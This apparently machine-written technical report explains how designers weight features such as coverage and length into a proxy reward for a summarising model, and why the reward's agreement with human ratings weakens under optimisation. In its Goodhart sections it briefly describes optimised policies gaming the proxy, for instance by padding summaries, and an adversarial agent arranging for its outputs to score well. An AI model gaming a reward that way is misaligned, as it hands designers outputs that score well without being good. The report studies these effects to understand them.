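# Weighting reward features by their correlation with human ratings, and why the correlation weakens under optimisation

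## What a feature-weighted reward is and how it is used

A feature-weighted reward is a score for the outputs of a generative AI system, such as a language model that writes summaries. The designer picks a few measurable properties of an output, called *features*, multiplies each by a number, called its *weight*, and adds up the results. The total is called the *proxy reward* because it stands in for *true quality*, the average judgement of careful human raters, which no program can compute directly. Designers often set the weights so that the total agrees with people's ratings of existing outputs. They then optimise the system by retraining it or filtering what it produces, so that its outputs score higher. As they do this, the proxy reward's agreement with human judgement usually weakens.

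### A summariser as the example

Take a language model that summarises news articles, and suppose that people have rated 500 of its summaries for overall quality. These 500 are the *rated set*. Each summary also gets a value on three features:

- *coverage*, the share of the article's main points that the summary contains, as judged by a second language model with a prompt for the purpose;
- *length*, in words;
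- *freedom from repetition*, the share of the summary's three-word phrases that occur only once.

Two of these are fractions and one is a word count, so adding the raw values would let length swamp the rest. The usual fix is the *z-score*: take the feature's value, subtract its mean on the rated set, and divide by its standard deviation there (roughly, the typical distance from the mean). Writing $x_j(y)$ for the value of feature $j$ on summary $y$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ for the mean and standard deviation, the proxy reward is

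$$R(y) = \sum_j w_j\, z_j(y), \qquad z_j(y) = \frac{x_j(y) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}.$$

Here is the sum for one summary, with invented numbers:

| Feature | Mean | Standard deviation | This summary | z-score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.75 | +1 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Length | 80 | 20 | 100 | +1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Freedom from repetition | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 | −1 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

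The total is +0.4. A summary that is average on all three features scores zero. The weight on length is positive because raters in this invented set liked longer summaries somewhat better. The sum is linear, so an extra 20 words adds 0.2 whether the summary has 60 words or 600.

### What it means for the reward to correlate with ratings

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation would be 1 if the 500 ratings went up in exact proportion to the proxy reward, and near 0 if the reward carried no information about the ratings. Rank correlations, such as Spearman's and Kendall's, use only the order of the items.

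Neither kind of correlation depends on the overall level of the scores, so a reward can be much too high and still correlate well with human ratings, as long as it is too high for good and bad outputs alike. *CogEvol* (2026), which describes a system that generates pages for learning environments, checks a training reward against human ratings of 128 pages and reports Spearman's correlation as the main figure. On a common scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings averaged 0.25.

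Simple text features correlate loosely with human judgement. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) had experts rate the summaries that 16 neural systems wrote of 100 news articles, then compared how the ratings and various automatic measures ranked the systems. Repetition of two-word phrases had a Kendall correlation of −0.46 with relevance, the raters' term for picking out the important content. This means that in nearly three quarters of the pairs of systems, the more repetitive one was rated lower for relevance. Length had a correlation of 0.16 with relevance, which is close to chance. It correlated more strongly with factual consistency (0.43) and hardly at all with coherence (−0.03). So even the sign of a feature's correlation can depend on which quality the raters are judging.

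### Why designers use one

The first reason is that having people score every output during training would be too slow and expensive. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 64,832 human comparisons between summaries, which took thousands of hours of paid labelling. A single training run of their summariser then needed scores for a million summaries, about fifteen for every comparison gathered in the whole project. Their reward was a neural network and not a weighted sum, but anyone who wants to train on human judgement faces the same problem.

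Reliable human ratings are also hard to get. Fabbri and colleagues recruited three experts, whose agreement coefficient was only 0.41 on the first pass, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they reviewed their disagreements. Crowd workers rated the same summaries under the same instructions, and the correlation between their average ratings and the experts' was about zero. This is why the definition of true quality above specifies *careful* raters. It is also a reason to spend a limited budget on a few hundred good ratings and use a formula to score the remaining outputs.

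The second reason is that a designer can read the weights. Go, Kruszewski and colleagues built a reward of this type in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (2023). A prompted language model scored each response on 13 features, including helpfulness, factuality, repetitiveness and being too long. The researchers added raw length as a fourteenth feature, standardised every feature to mean 0 and variance 1, and fitted one weight to each. The reward therefore has only 14 fitted weights, while the conventional reward model they compared it with had about three billion parameters.

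Reading the weights can reveal mistakes before any training starts. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Anthropic's document on how its model Claude should behave into a long list of scored criteria. They fitted weights to 89 of these, using rankings from language models rather than people. For one of the three models they worked with, the weight on sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was positive, although the document discourages sycophancy. They could see the mistake in the list and replace the weight with a penalty. Models they trained with the penalty became much less sensitive to whether the user claimed to like a text. The mistake would probably have taken longer to find in a neural reward model.

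Some designers choose the weights themselves instead of fitting them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, trained a summariser on a reward for matching the sources' topics plus a reward for keeping to a target length. They divided each reward by its standard deviation, then doubled the weight on topics. This is z-scoring without subtracting the mean, which would shift every summary's score by the same amount and not change the ranking. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a reward for how much of the original text a model can reconstruct from the summary, minus a penalty proportional to length, because rewarding reconstruction alone may favour overly long summaries.

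Some rewards are not linear in their features. One experiment in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) scores a text on 12 features of style, such as mean sentence length and commas per hundred words. A feature gets full marks if it is within one standard deviation of the value for a human text, and fewer marks the further it is outside that range in either direction. The experiment then multiplies a separate content score by the average of the 12 feature scores. A text can therefore lose marks for having too many commas or too few, whereas a plain weighted sum always increases with more of a positively weighted feature.

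### Optimising the summariser

For any article, the summariser could write many different summaries, some more probable than others. A *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The *base policy* is the model before optimisation, and the rated set usually comes from it.

The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which draws $n$ summaries of the same article from the base policy, computes the proxy reward of each, and keeps the highest-scoring one, leaving the model unchanged. *Reinforcement learning* repeats a cycle in which the model writes summaries, the proxy reward scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring summaries more probable. Gaebler and colleagues used an intermediate method, in which they picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and then trained the model to imitate those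 candidates.

How far has the optimised policy moved? The standard measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Draw outputs from the optimised policy $\pi$, take the logarithm of how many times more probable each one is under $\pi$ than under the base policy $\pi_0$, and average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

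It is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

For best-of-n there is an exact formula, provided that no two outputs tie. Let $u$ be the share of base-policy outputs that score below a given output. Best-of-n makes that output $n u^{n-1}$ times as probable as before, because the other $n-1$ draws must all score lower. Among the winners, the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

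$$\log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The KL divergence for best-of-n comes to 1.2 nats for $n = 8$, 3.2 for $n = 64$ and 5.2 for $n = 512$, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many drafts. Reinforcement learning goes much further. The final policies of Stiennon and colleagues ended up 14 and 18 nats from their starting points, and best-of-n would need more than three million drafts per article to reach 14. This comparison is rough, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. They advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods.

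Designers often limit this movement by subtracting a multiple of the log-ratio from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues did so partly to stop the policy from producing summaries too different from those the reward model was trained on.

### The ratings come first

Put together, the procedure has three steps:

1. People rate a set of outputs from the base policy.
2. The designer fits the weights, so that the weighted sum of z-scores predicts the ratings as well as it can.
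3. The designer optimises the policy for the weighted sum.

Raters scored the 500 summaries before step 3, so the correlation between proxy reward and ratings covers only what the summariser wrote before it was optimised. Best-of-64 selects summaries that the base policy would occasionally write, but it picks the top one in 64 by a score that contains errors. After reinforcement learning, the summariser may produce summaries that the base policy would practically never write. In early trials, Li and colleagues got summaries up to five times as long as they wanted. In the example above, a summary five times the average length would lie 16 standard deviations above the mean, and almost certainly none of the 500 rated summaries is anything like it.

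A designer can go back to step 1 with the new outputs, as Stiennon and colleagues did several times during their project. But this means paying for more ratings, and designers use a formula largely to avoid that expense.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry is older than language models. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This is Goodhart's law, which most people know in a later, shorter form: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

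As it stands, the law gives no reason for the collapse. Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, argued that at least four different mechanisms go under the one name, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, worked them out in more detail. In terms of a proxy reward:

- **Regressional:** selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for its error, so true quality rises less than the proxy suggests.
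- **Extremal:** optimisation reaches outputs unlike those on which people observed the relation between proxy and quality, and the relation may not hold there.
- **Causal:** the proxy and true quality go together without the proxy producing the quality, so forcing the proxy up need not improve anything.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with goals of its own knows which proxy the designer uses, and arranges for outputs that serve those goals to score well.

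Garrabrant illustrates all four with height and basketball skill, which are correlated. In the first three examples, height is the proxy for skill. In the regressional example, height does help, but a random seven-footer would probably lose to the best player, whom Garrabrant put at 6'3". In the extremal example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk. In the adversarial example, aspiring professionals might lie about their height. In the causal example, skill is the proxy for height, and someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball, which doesn't make them grow.

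This report is mainly about the regressional and extremal effects. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that these require only selection on a score, so they can arise even in best-of-n, where nobody alters the model or tries to cheat. According to Garrabrant, the causal effect goes away when one only picks among samples, but reinforcement learning also changes the model. Gao and colleagues give the example of answers that are long because they are informative. A policy optimised for length may produce long answers without the information. They expected this effect to look much like the regressional one in their data. They thought their 2022 models were too weak to produce the adversarial effect, but warned that later models might be strong enough.

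## How the weights are fitted to human ratings

The summariser example used made-up weights. To fit them to the 500 rated summaries, a designer starts by computing correlations. Suppose coverage correlates with the ratings at 0.50, length at 0.45 and freedom from repetition at 0.20. Suppose also that coverage and length correlate with each other at 0.80, because a longer summary has room for more of the article's points, and that freedom from repetition is uncorrelated with both.

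These numbers determine how well any set of weights will agree with the ratings. Let $r$ be the list of the features' correlations with the ratings, $C$ the table of the features' correlations with one another, and $w$ the weights. The proxy reward then correlates with the ratings at

$$\rho(w) = \frac{w^\top r}{\sqrt{w^\top C\, w}}.$$

The numerator measures how much the weighted sum varies with the ratings, and the denominator is the sum's standard deviation. Doubling every weight leaves $\rho$ unchanged, so only the proportions between the weights affect $\rho$.

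### Three sets of weights for the same features

One easy method is to give each feature a weight equal to its own correlation with the ratings, here 0.50, 0.45 and 0.20. An even easier one is to give every feature a weight of 1, after checking that higher values are better. *Least-squares regression* takes more work. It finds the weights that minimise the average squared difference between the weighted sum and the standardised ratings, and those weights also give the highest possible $\rho$. The solution is

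$$w = C^{-1} r.$$

Freedom from repetition is unrelated to the other features, so its weight stays at 0.20. For the other two the formula gives

$$w_{\text{coverage}} = \frac{0.50 - 0.80 \times 0.45}{1 - 0.80^2} = 0.39, \qquad w_{\text{length}} = \frac{0.45 - 0.80 \times 0.50}{1 - 0.80^2} = 0.14.$$

Length gets a low weight because coverage explains most of its correlation with the ratings. Longer summaries tend to cover more, and raters like coverage, so length would correlate with the ratings at 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 even if raters didn't care about length itself. The actual correlation is 0.45, so the numerator of length's weight is only the extra 0.05. The denominator is 0.36, the share of length's variance that coverage doesn't predict.

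| Method | Coverage | Length | Freedom from repetition | Correlation with ratings | Gain from 20 extra words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.545 | 0.25 |
| Correlation weights | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.533 | 0.49 |
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.536 | 0.47 |

The last column shows how much the proxy reward rises if a summary gets 20 words longer and nothing else changes. The unit is each reward's standard deviation on the rated set, so the three rows are comparable.

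These rewards correlate almost equally well with the ratings, but two of them reward extra words nearly twice as much as the third. A reward that ignores length (0.50 for coverage, 0.20 for freedom from repetition) correlates with the ratings at 0.539, which is higher than two of the three rows. Even a reward that penalises length, with weights of 0.6, −0.1 and 0.2, reaches 0.526. Readers can therefore tell very little about how a reward treats length from its correlation alone.

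This happens because length and coverage are closely related in the rated summaries. The regression reward and the equal-weight reward have a correlation of 0.98 on the rated set, so they rank the 500 summaries in nearly the same order. The rankings differ on summaries that are much longer than expected from their coverage, and the set contains few of those. A rated summary's length is typically within about 12 words of the length predicted from its coverage, but an optimised summariser could easily add 60 words of padding.

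### Double counting and unexpected signs

Coverage and length both reflect roughly how much material the summary contains, so correlation weights and equal weights count that amount twice. If the designer adds length in characters as a fourth feature, they count it a third time. This second measure of length makes length count for more, although nobody decided that it should.

Regression avoids double counting, but its weights become unstable when features overlap. The standard error of a weight, meaning its typical error from the luck of which summaries people happened to rate, is

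$$\mathrm{SE}(w_j) = \sqrt{\frac{1 - R^2}{(n - k - 1)(1 - R_j^2)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of ratings, $k$ the number of features, $R$ the reward's correlation with the ratings, and $R_j^2$ the share of feature $j$'s variance that the other features predict. For length this comes to $\sqrt{0.703/(496 \times 0.36)}$, or about 0.06. The weight of 0.14 could therefore plausibly be anything from 0.02 to 0.26, even with 500 ratings. If length were unrelated to coverage, the standard error would be 0.04.

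The problem gets much worse when the list includes both word count and character count. The data determine the sum of the two weights fairly well but barely constrain how it is divided between them, so the fit may give one a large positive weight and the other a large negative weight.

*Ridge regression* steadies the weights by adding a penalty on their squares. The solution becomes

$$w = (C + \lambda I)^{-1} r,$$

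where $I$ is the identity matrix and the designer chooses $\lambda$, usually by checking which value predicts best on ratings left out of the fit. At $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary regression. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights shrink and their proportions approach those of the correlation weights. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the example gives 0.24, 0.17 and 0.13, and a correlation of 0.542. Ridge regression splits the credit evenly between near-duplicates, which is sensible for prediction. But it also moves weight from coverage back towards length, and the price of 20 extra words rises from 0.25 to 0.41 standard deviations. A designer who adds a ridge penalty to get steadier weights has also made padding more profitable, probably without noticing.

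A feature's weight can also have the opposite sign from its correlation with the ratings. If length correlated with the ratings at 0.35 instead of 0.45, that would be less than the 0.40 that coverage alone accounts for, so regression would give length a weight of −0.14, even though raters generally gave longer summaries higher ratings. The weight is negative because, unlike the correlation, it measures the effect of length among summaries with the same coverage, and among those the raters preferred the shorter ones.

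A negative weight may also be due to chance. With 100 rated summaries instead of 500, the standard error on length would be about 0.14, as large as the weight. A feature whose true weight is +0.14 would then get a negative estimate about one time in six.

Designers often forbid negative weights for features that they regard as good. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) did so in *REMOR* after a fit to people's choices between peer reviews gave some features negative weights. The constraint usually reduces agreement with the raters only slightly. In the variant with the negative length weight, it sets that weight to zero and the correlation falls from 0.545 to 0.539. This corrects an error if the negative sign is an accident, but if the raters really do dislike padding, it removes the only term in the reward that would have discouraged it.

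### Fitting to choices between pairs

Many projects collect choices instead of ratings, because people find it easier to say which of two summaries is better than to give each a number. The usual model for such data is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It makes the probability that a person prefers summary $a$ to summary $b$ depend on the difference between their scores:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}.$$

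Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 0.4 gives 60%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Since $R$ is a weighted sum, $R(a) - R(b)$ is the same weighted sum applied to the differences between the two summaries' z-scores. The weights can therefore be fitted by ordinary *logistic regression*, which finds the weights that make people's actual choices most probable. Go and colleagues fitted their 14 weights this way, with a penalty on the weights to favour the most important features.

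The points about overlapping features also apply when people choose between two summaries. If the longer summary nearly always has better coverage, we cannot tell from people's choices whether they were responding to length or coverage.

Pairs have one clear advantage over ratings, which is that when both summaries are of the same article, the article's own effects cancel out of the difference. With separate ratings, a feature can get a weight because articles that are easy to summarise happen to produce high values of it. Such a weight doesn't help an optimiser, which chooses between summaries of one article. Designers who have only ratings can get much of the same benefit by subtracting each article's average from its ratings and feature values before fitting.

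### Noise in the ratings and in the features

Raters are inconsistent, and this lowers every correlation with their ratings. If the *reliability* of the ratings is the share of their variance that reflects true quality rather than random error, then

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{correlation with true quality} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

Noise in human ratings lowers their correlation with a reward, an effect statisticians call *attenuation*. The *SummEval* experts reached an agreement coefficient of 0.41 on their first pass. If that is the reliability of a single expert, a reward that correlates with true quality at 0.70 would correlate at only 0.45 with one expert's ratings. Averaging the ratings of three such experts would raise the reliability to about 0.68 and the observed correlation to 0.58. A low correlation can therefore mean a poor reward or poor ratings, and only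 repeated ratings of the same outputs can distinguish the two.

Random error in the ratings shrinks every feature's correlation by the same factor, so it makes the fitted weights less precise but leaves their proportions the same on average. Errors that raters share are worse because they bias the weights. If tired raters rate long summaries too generously, the fit will give length extra weight, and collecting more ratings from the same people will make that weight look more certain without correcting it.

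Noise in the features shifts the weights too. In the example, a language model judges coverage with some error, while a program counts words exactly. Suppose the designer switches to a cheaper judge, and 19% of the variance in its coverage scores is random error on top of what the old judge measured. The correlation of coverage with the ratings falls from 0.50 to 0.45, and its correlation with length falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Regression now gives coverage and length the same weight, 0.26 each. The weight on length has nearly doubled, although the raters and the summaries are the same as before, because length now stands in for the coverage that the judge fails to measure. This matters for any reward that mixes language-model judgements with exact counts, because the exact counts are usually also the easiest features to increase.

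### Screening many features

Overfitting is a minor worry with three features and 500 ratings, but it becomes serious when a designer computes hundreds of features and keeps the ones that correlate best. If 200 extra features have nothing to do with quality, about ten of them will still pass the usual 5% significance test on 500 ratings by chance, with positive or negative correlations of around 0.10.

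Adding those ten to the three real features raises the correlation on the rated set from 0.545 to about 0.64. On new summaries from the same model it would be about 0.46, lower than before, because the ten features add only noise. *Cross-validation*, which fits the weights on part of the ratings and tests them on the rest, detects this only if the designer also repeats the screening within each part. If the screening used all the ratings, the test will still overstate the correlation.

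An *L1 penalty*, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many weights to exactly zero, so it screens features and fits their weights in one step. This is convenient for prediction, but the features it keeps are a poor guide to what raters value. When features overlap, it tends to keep the one most correlated with the ratings in that sample, which may be length in one sample and coverage in the next.

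### Dawes's case for equal weights

Fitted weights are unsteady, and the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued against fitting them in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). An improper linear model is one whose weights nobody has optimised. They may be equal or chosen by intuition.

The main example concerned 111 graduate students in psychology at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated from outstanding to failing. Dawes predicted the ratings from test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's earlier college. Regression weights, fitted on half of the students and tested on the others, gave a correlation of 0.38. Equal weights gave 0.48. The average rating from the admissions committee that had selected the students gave 0.19, although this figure was calculated from only 23 of them. All three correlations would probably have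 been higher across the full pool of applicants, since the sample contained only admitted students. With so few students, the gap between 0.38 and 0.48 could also be partly due to chance.

Dawes argues that people are good at choosing which variables matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them. In one study Dawes cites, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded a number of features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did. This supports designing a reward as a formula that combines features, but a formula fitted to the doctors' overall ratings would have been no better a guide to survival than the ratings themselves.

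Weights fitted to human ratings can predict outcomes better than the raters do. Dawes reports several studies in which a linear model of a judge's decisions predicted the outcome better than the judge did. In one of them, this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. The usual explanation is that the model applies the judge's general policy without the day-to-day inconsistency.

One apparent exception involved bank loan officers who predicted which firms would go bankrupt. In the original analysis, 77% of the officers beat the models of their own judgements. But several of the financial ratios were heavily skewed, and when another researcher transformed them before fitting, 72% of the models beat the officers. Word counts and repetition rates are often skewed too. A z-score changes only the centre and spread of a distribution, so taking logarithms or a similar step first is worthwhile.

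Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 to 20 ratings per feature before it beats equal weights, though the number depends on how predictable the ratings are and how the features overlap. By that rule, the 89 weights that Gaebler and colleagues fitted would require about 1,300 to 1,800 ratings.

For the summariser one can work the answer out. If $R$ is the correlation that ideal weights would reach, weights fitted to $n$ ratings will on average reach roughly

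$$R\left(1 - \frac{(k-1)(1-R^2)}{2nR^2}\right)$$

on new summaries from the same model. With $R = 0.545$ and three features, this equals the 0.536 of equal weights at about 150 ratings. Below that number equal weights do better on average, and above it regression does, though never by more than 0.009.

Equal weights do well here because all three features are useful. Adding one worthless feature lowers the equal-weight correlation from 0.536 to 0.486, while regression with 500 ratings gives that feature a weight near zero, so its correlation barely falls. Dawes's method depends on a person having chosen the features well.

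Later researchers have disagreed about how far the advice extends. Dana and Dawes (2004), in *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, drew samples from large real and synthetic datasets, computed weights from each sample, and tested them on the full dataset. They recommended equal or correlation weights in nearly every situation a social scientist is likely to meet. Nelson (2018), in *Simpler Isn't Better*, repeated part of the work under only those conditions plausible for the social sciences, and instead recommended keeping ordinary regression unless there is strong prior knowledge of how the quantities in the model are related.

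A reward designer can often collect several hundred ratings for a dozen features, which favours regression. But both sides of this debate consider only prediction on more data of the same kind, not what happens when somebody uses the weights to decide what to produce. For that purpose, the large differences in the weight on length matter more than differences in the third decimal place of the correlation.

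### From PARADISE to MetaMetrics

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T proposed scoring telephone dialogue systems by a weighted sum of z-scored measures, such as task success and the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings. They would set the weights by regressing users' satisfaction ratings on these measures. Their worked example, with invented data for 16 users, initially included the total number of utterances as well. They dropped that measure because it correlated with repair utterances at 0.91 and added nothing significant to the regression. They warned researchers to be cautious about applying the fitted weights to other systems or tasks.

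The fit was looser on real systems. *Empirically Evaluating an Adaptable Spoken Dialogue System* applied the method to a train-timetable service, where the weighted sum accounted for 55% of the variance in satisfaction, equivalent to a correlation of 0.74.

*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* describes ELVIS, a system that let people hear their email by phone. From about fifteen candidate measures, a stepwise regression kept four: the user's belief that the task was complete (weight 0.27), speech recognition accuracy (0.54), the rate at which users interrupted (−0.09), and the rate at which the system said that it had not understood (+0.15). Together they accounted for 39% of the variance in users' ratings. The last weight is more likely to be positive because that measure overlaps with the recognition score, which was partly based on these rejections,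 than because users liked being told that the system hadn't understood them.

The ELVIS project then used this weighted sum as the reward for reinforcement learning. The odd weight on rejections probably did little damage, because the system was learning when to take the initiative and how to present messages, while its way of handling rejections stayed fixed. A system that controlled rejections could have raised its reward by misunderstanding people more often. Six new users gave the trained version an average satisfaction score of 31.7 on a scale from 8 to 40, compared with 27.5 during training.

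Weights also depend on who did the rating. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), PARADISE weights fitted on novice users could not predict the satisfaction of experienced users of the same system.

In *MetaMetrics*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to text and image captions. Their features were existing automatic metrics, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. For most tasks they chose the weights that maximised Kendall's rank correlation with human scores. No formula like $C^{-1}r$ gives these weights, because a rank correlation changes in jumps as the weights change. They therefore used *Bayesian optimisation*, which tries a few sets of weights, builds a statistical model of how the correlation depends on them, and uses that model to pick the next set. For summaries they ran about a hundred rounds.

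Searching for weights improved on equal weights in question answering but not in a test on machine translation. In the translation test, equal weights averaged a correlation of 0.824 with human judgement, and the searched weights averaged 0.819. In question answering, the searched weights reached 0.512. Equal weights reached only 0.449, below the 0.494 of METEOR, a word-overlap metric, used alone. Equal weights probably did worse there because the pool contained many weak metrics, which diluted the good ones.

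The choice of features mattered far more than the weighting. On the *SummEval* summaries, combining older metrics with weights found by search gave an average correlation with human ratings of 0.174. When the pool included metrics based on language models, the correlation was 0.433, but one of these metrics, in which GPT-4 grades the summary, reached 0.422 alone.

Winata and colleagues also present the weights as a way to see which metrics matter, though their results call for more caution in this use. They note that the search often drops one of two highly correlated metrics, such as two versions of the overlap score ROUGE. Which one it keeps makes little difference when evaluating existing outputs, but a zero weight doesn't mean that raters were indifferent to what the dropped metric measures.

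### Keeping every set of weights that fits

All these methods return one set of weights, although many different sets fit about equally well. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose to keep them all. Each time a person prefers outcome $a$ to outcome $b$, the weights must satisfy

$$w^\top \big(x(a) - x(b)\big) \ge 0,$$

where $x$ is the list of feature values. Geometrically, the choice cuts the space of possible weights with a flat plane through the origin and discards one side. After many choices, the region that remains contains every set of weights consistent with all of them, and the designer gets the whole region as the result.

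The method constructs informative hypothetical pairs instead of looking for them in a dataset. At each step, an algorithm finds a central point of the remaining region, constructs a pair whose plane passes through that point, and asks the person to choose. Each answer removes a large part of the region. The number of questions needed grows in proportion to $n \log(nR/\epsilon)$, where $n$ is now the number of features, $R$ is the size of the starting region and $\epsilon$ is the precision wanted.

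Made-up pairs of summaries are a good way to distinguish sets of weights for coverage and length that were hard to tell apart using the 500 ratings. A rater could choose between an 80-word summary that covers 75% of the main points and a 120-word summary that covers 60%, equally free of repetition. In z-scores, the shorter one is ahead by 1 on coverage and the longer one by 2 on length. The shorter summary scores higher under the regression weights, 0.39 to 0.28, but lower under the correlation weights, 0.50 to 0.90, and equal weights, 1 to 2. If the rater prefers the shorter summary, that rules out the correlation and equal weights.

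The guarantee holds only if the answers are right. Shi and Knox stress that the region never contains a contradiction, but this is because the procedure skips any question whose answer follows from earlier ones. One wrong answer permanently removes the correct weights, and no later answer will reveal the mistake. Such mistakes would be common, given how often the *SummEval* experts disagreed on their first pass. The default starting region also excludes negative weights, so a designer who suspects that raters dislike padding has to widen it first. The paper reports no experiments, so nobody yet knows how well people answer questions about summaries that exist only as a list of feature values.

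## Selection on error: why true quality rises less than the score

The regression weights gave the summariser's reward a correlation of 0.545 with the ratings. If a program generates 16 summaries and picks the one with the highest reward, how much better than average will that summary be?

To keep the calculation simple, we assume that the ratings measure true quality without error, that the correlation is also 0.545 among summaries of a single article, and that high-scoring summaries follow the same relation as the rest. The extremal effect occurs when the last assumption fails.

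### What a correlation of 0.545 buys

Let $P$ be the proxy reward and $Q$ the true quality, both rescaled so that the base policy's summaries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the two are jointly normal (bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them) and correlate at $r$, then

$$Q = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is the part of quality that the features miss. It also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and it is independent of $P$. The program chooses by $P$ alone, so $E$ still averages zero among the summaries it keeps. Summaries that are $s$ standard deviations up on the proxy are therefore on average only $rs$ standard deviations up on true quality.

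The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 256 lies 2.83 above it. This gives:

| Drafts per article | Proxy reward of the winner | True quality of the winner | Correlation among winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.545 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 1.54 | 0.25 |

A program that could choose by true quality would gain the full 1.77 or 2.83. Choosing by the proxy gains just over half as much, because the features miss a lot. These gains are averages, and for some articles the chosen summary is worse than the base policy's average summary. This happens for about one article in seven when the proxy is used to choose from 16 summaries, and about one in 27 when it is used to choose from 256.

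Gao and colleagues describe the same effect in a different form, with the proxy equal to quality plus independent noise $Z$. If quality and noise are both normal with mean zero, the expected quality of an output with proxy score $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid P = p] = p\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction equals $r^2$, here 0.297, rather than $r$, because the proxy is now in units of quality, which makes its standard deviation $1/r$, or 1.83. In these units, the highest of the 256 scores is 5.19, of which 1.54 is quality and 3.65 is noise. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

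A reward with least-squares weights already includes this discount. With the weights 0.39, 0.14 and 0.20, the reward's standard deviation on the rated set is 0.545, so a summary 2.83 standard deviations above the mean has a raw score of 1.54, which is also its expected quality. With equal weights, a summary equally far above the mean would score 6.07 for about the same quality. A designer who reads raw scores as quality will therefore greatly overestimate quality with equal weights but not with least-squares weights, although the two rewards select almost equally good summaries.

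### Why this effect alone doesn't make quality fall

The fraction in the formula is always positive, so expected quality keeps rising with the proxy score. *Goodhart Taxonomy* therefore describes the regressional effect as by far the most benign of the four Goodhart effects, since the option with the highest proxy value is still the best to choose. It is also the hardest to avoid because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, any inexact metric has it.

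The noise doesn't even have to be independent of quality, provided that everything is normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the two to have a covariance $c$. If quality has variance $a$ and noise has variance $b$, outputs that score above a high threshold $m$ have an average quality of about

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m.$$

The numerator is the covariance between proxy and quality, so average quality rises with the threshold whenever the two correlate positively. Gao and colleagues observed quality rise and then fall, and concluded that something other than simple normal noise must have contributed.

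### Range restriction

The correlation in the last column of the table falls from 0.545 to 0.25 while quality rises by 1.54 standard deviations. The relation between reward and quality is the same in every row. The correlation falls because the winners all have high rewards, and this narrower range of rewards accounts for less of the variation in quality.

Suppose people rate only the top 10% of summaries by proxy reward. Within that group the standard deviation of the reward is 0.411 of what it was. The line relating reward to quality hasn't moved, and the scatter around the line hasn't changed either. If $u$ is the ratio of the new standard deviation to the old one, the correlation in the selected group is

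$$r_{\text{selected}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}} = \frac{0.545 \times 0.411}{\sqrt{0.703 + 0.050}} \approx 0.26.$$

This is range restriction, and psychologists who validate entrance tests have dealt with it for over a century. An army tests all its applicants but sees job performance only for those it admits. *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991) illustrates the problem with 5,000 simulated applicants whose test scores and performance correlate at 0.60. Among the better-scoring half, the correlation is only 0.398, though the regression line is the same. Correcting 0.398 for range restriction gives 0.577, close to the original 0.60.

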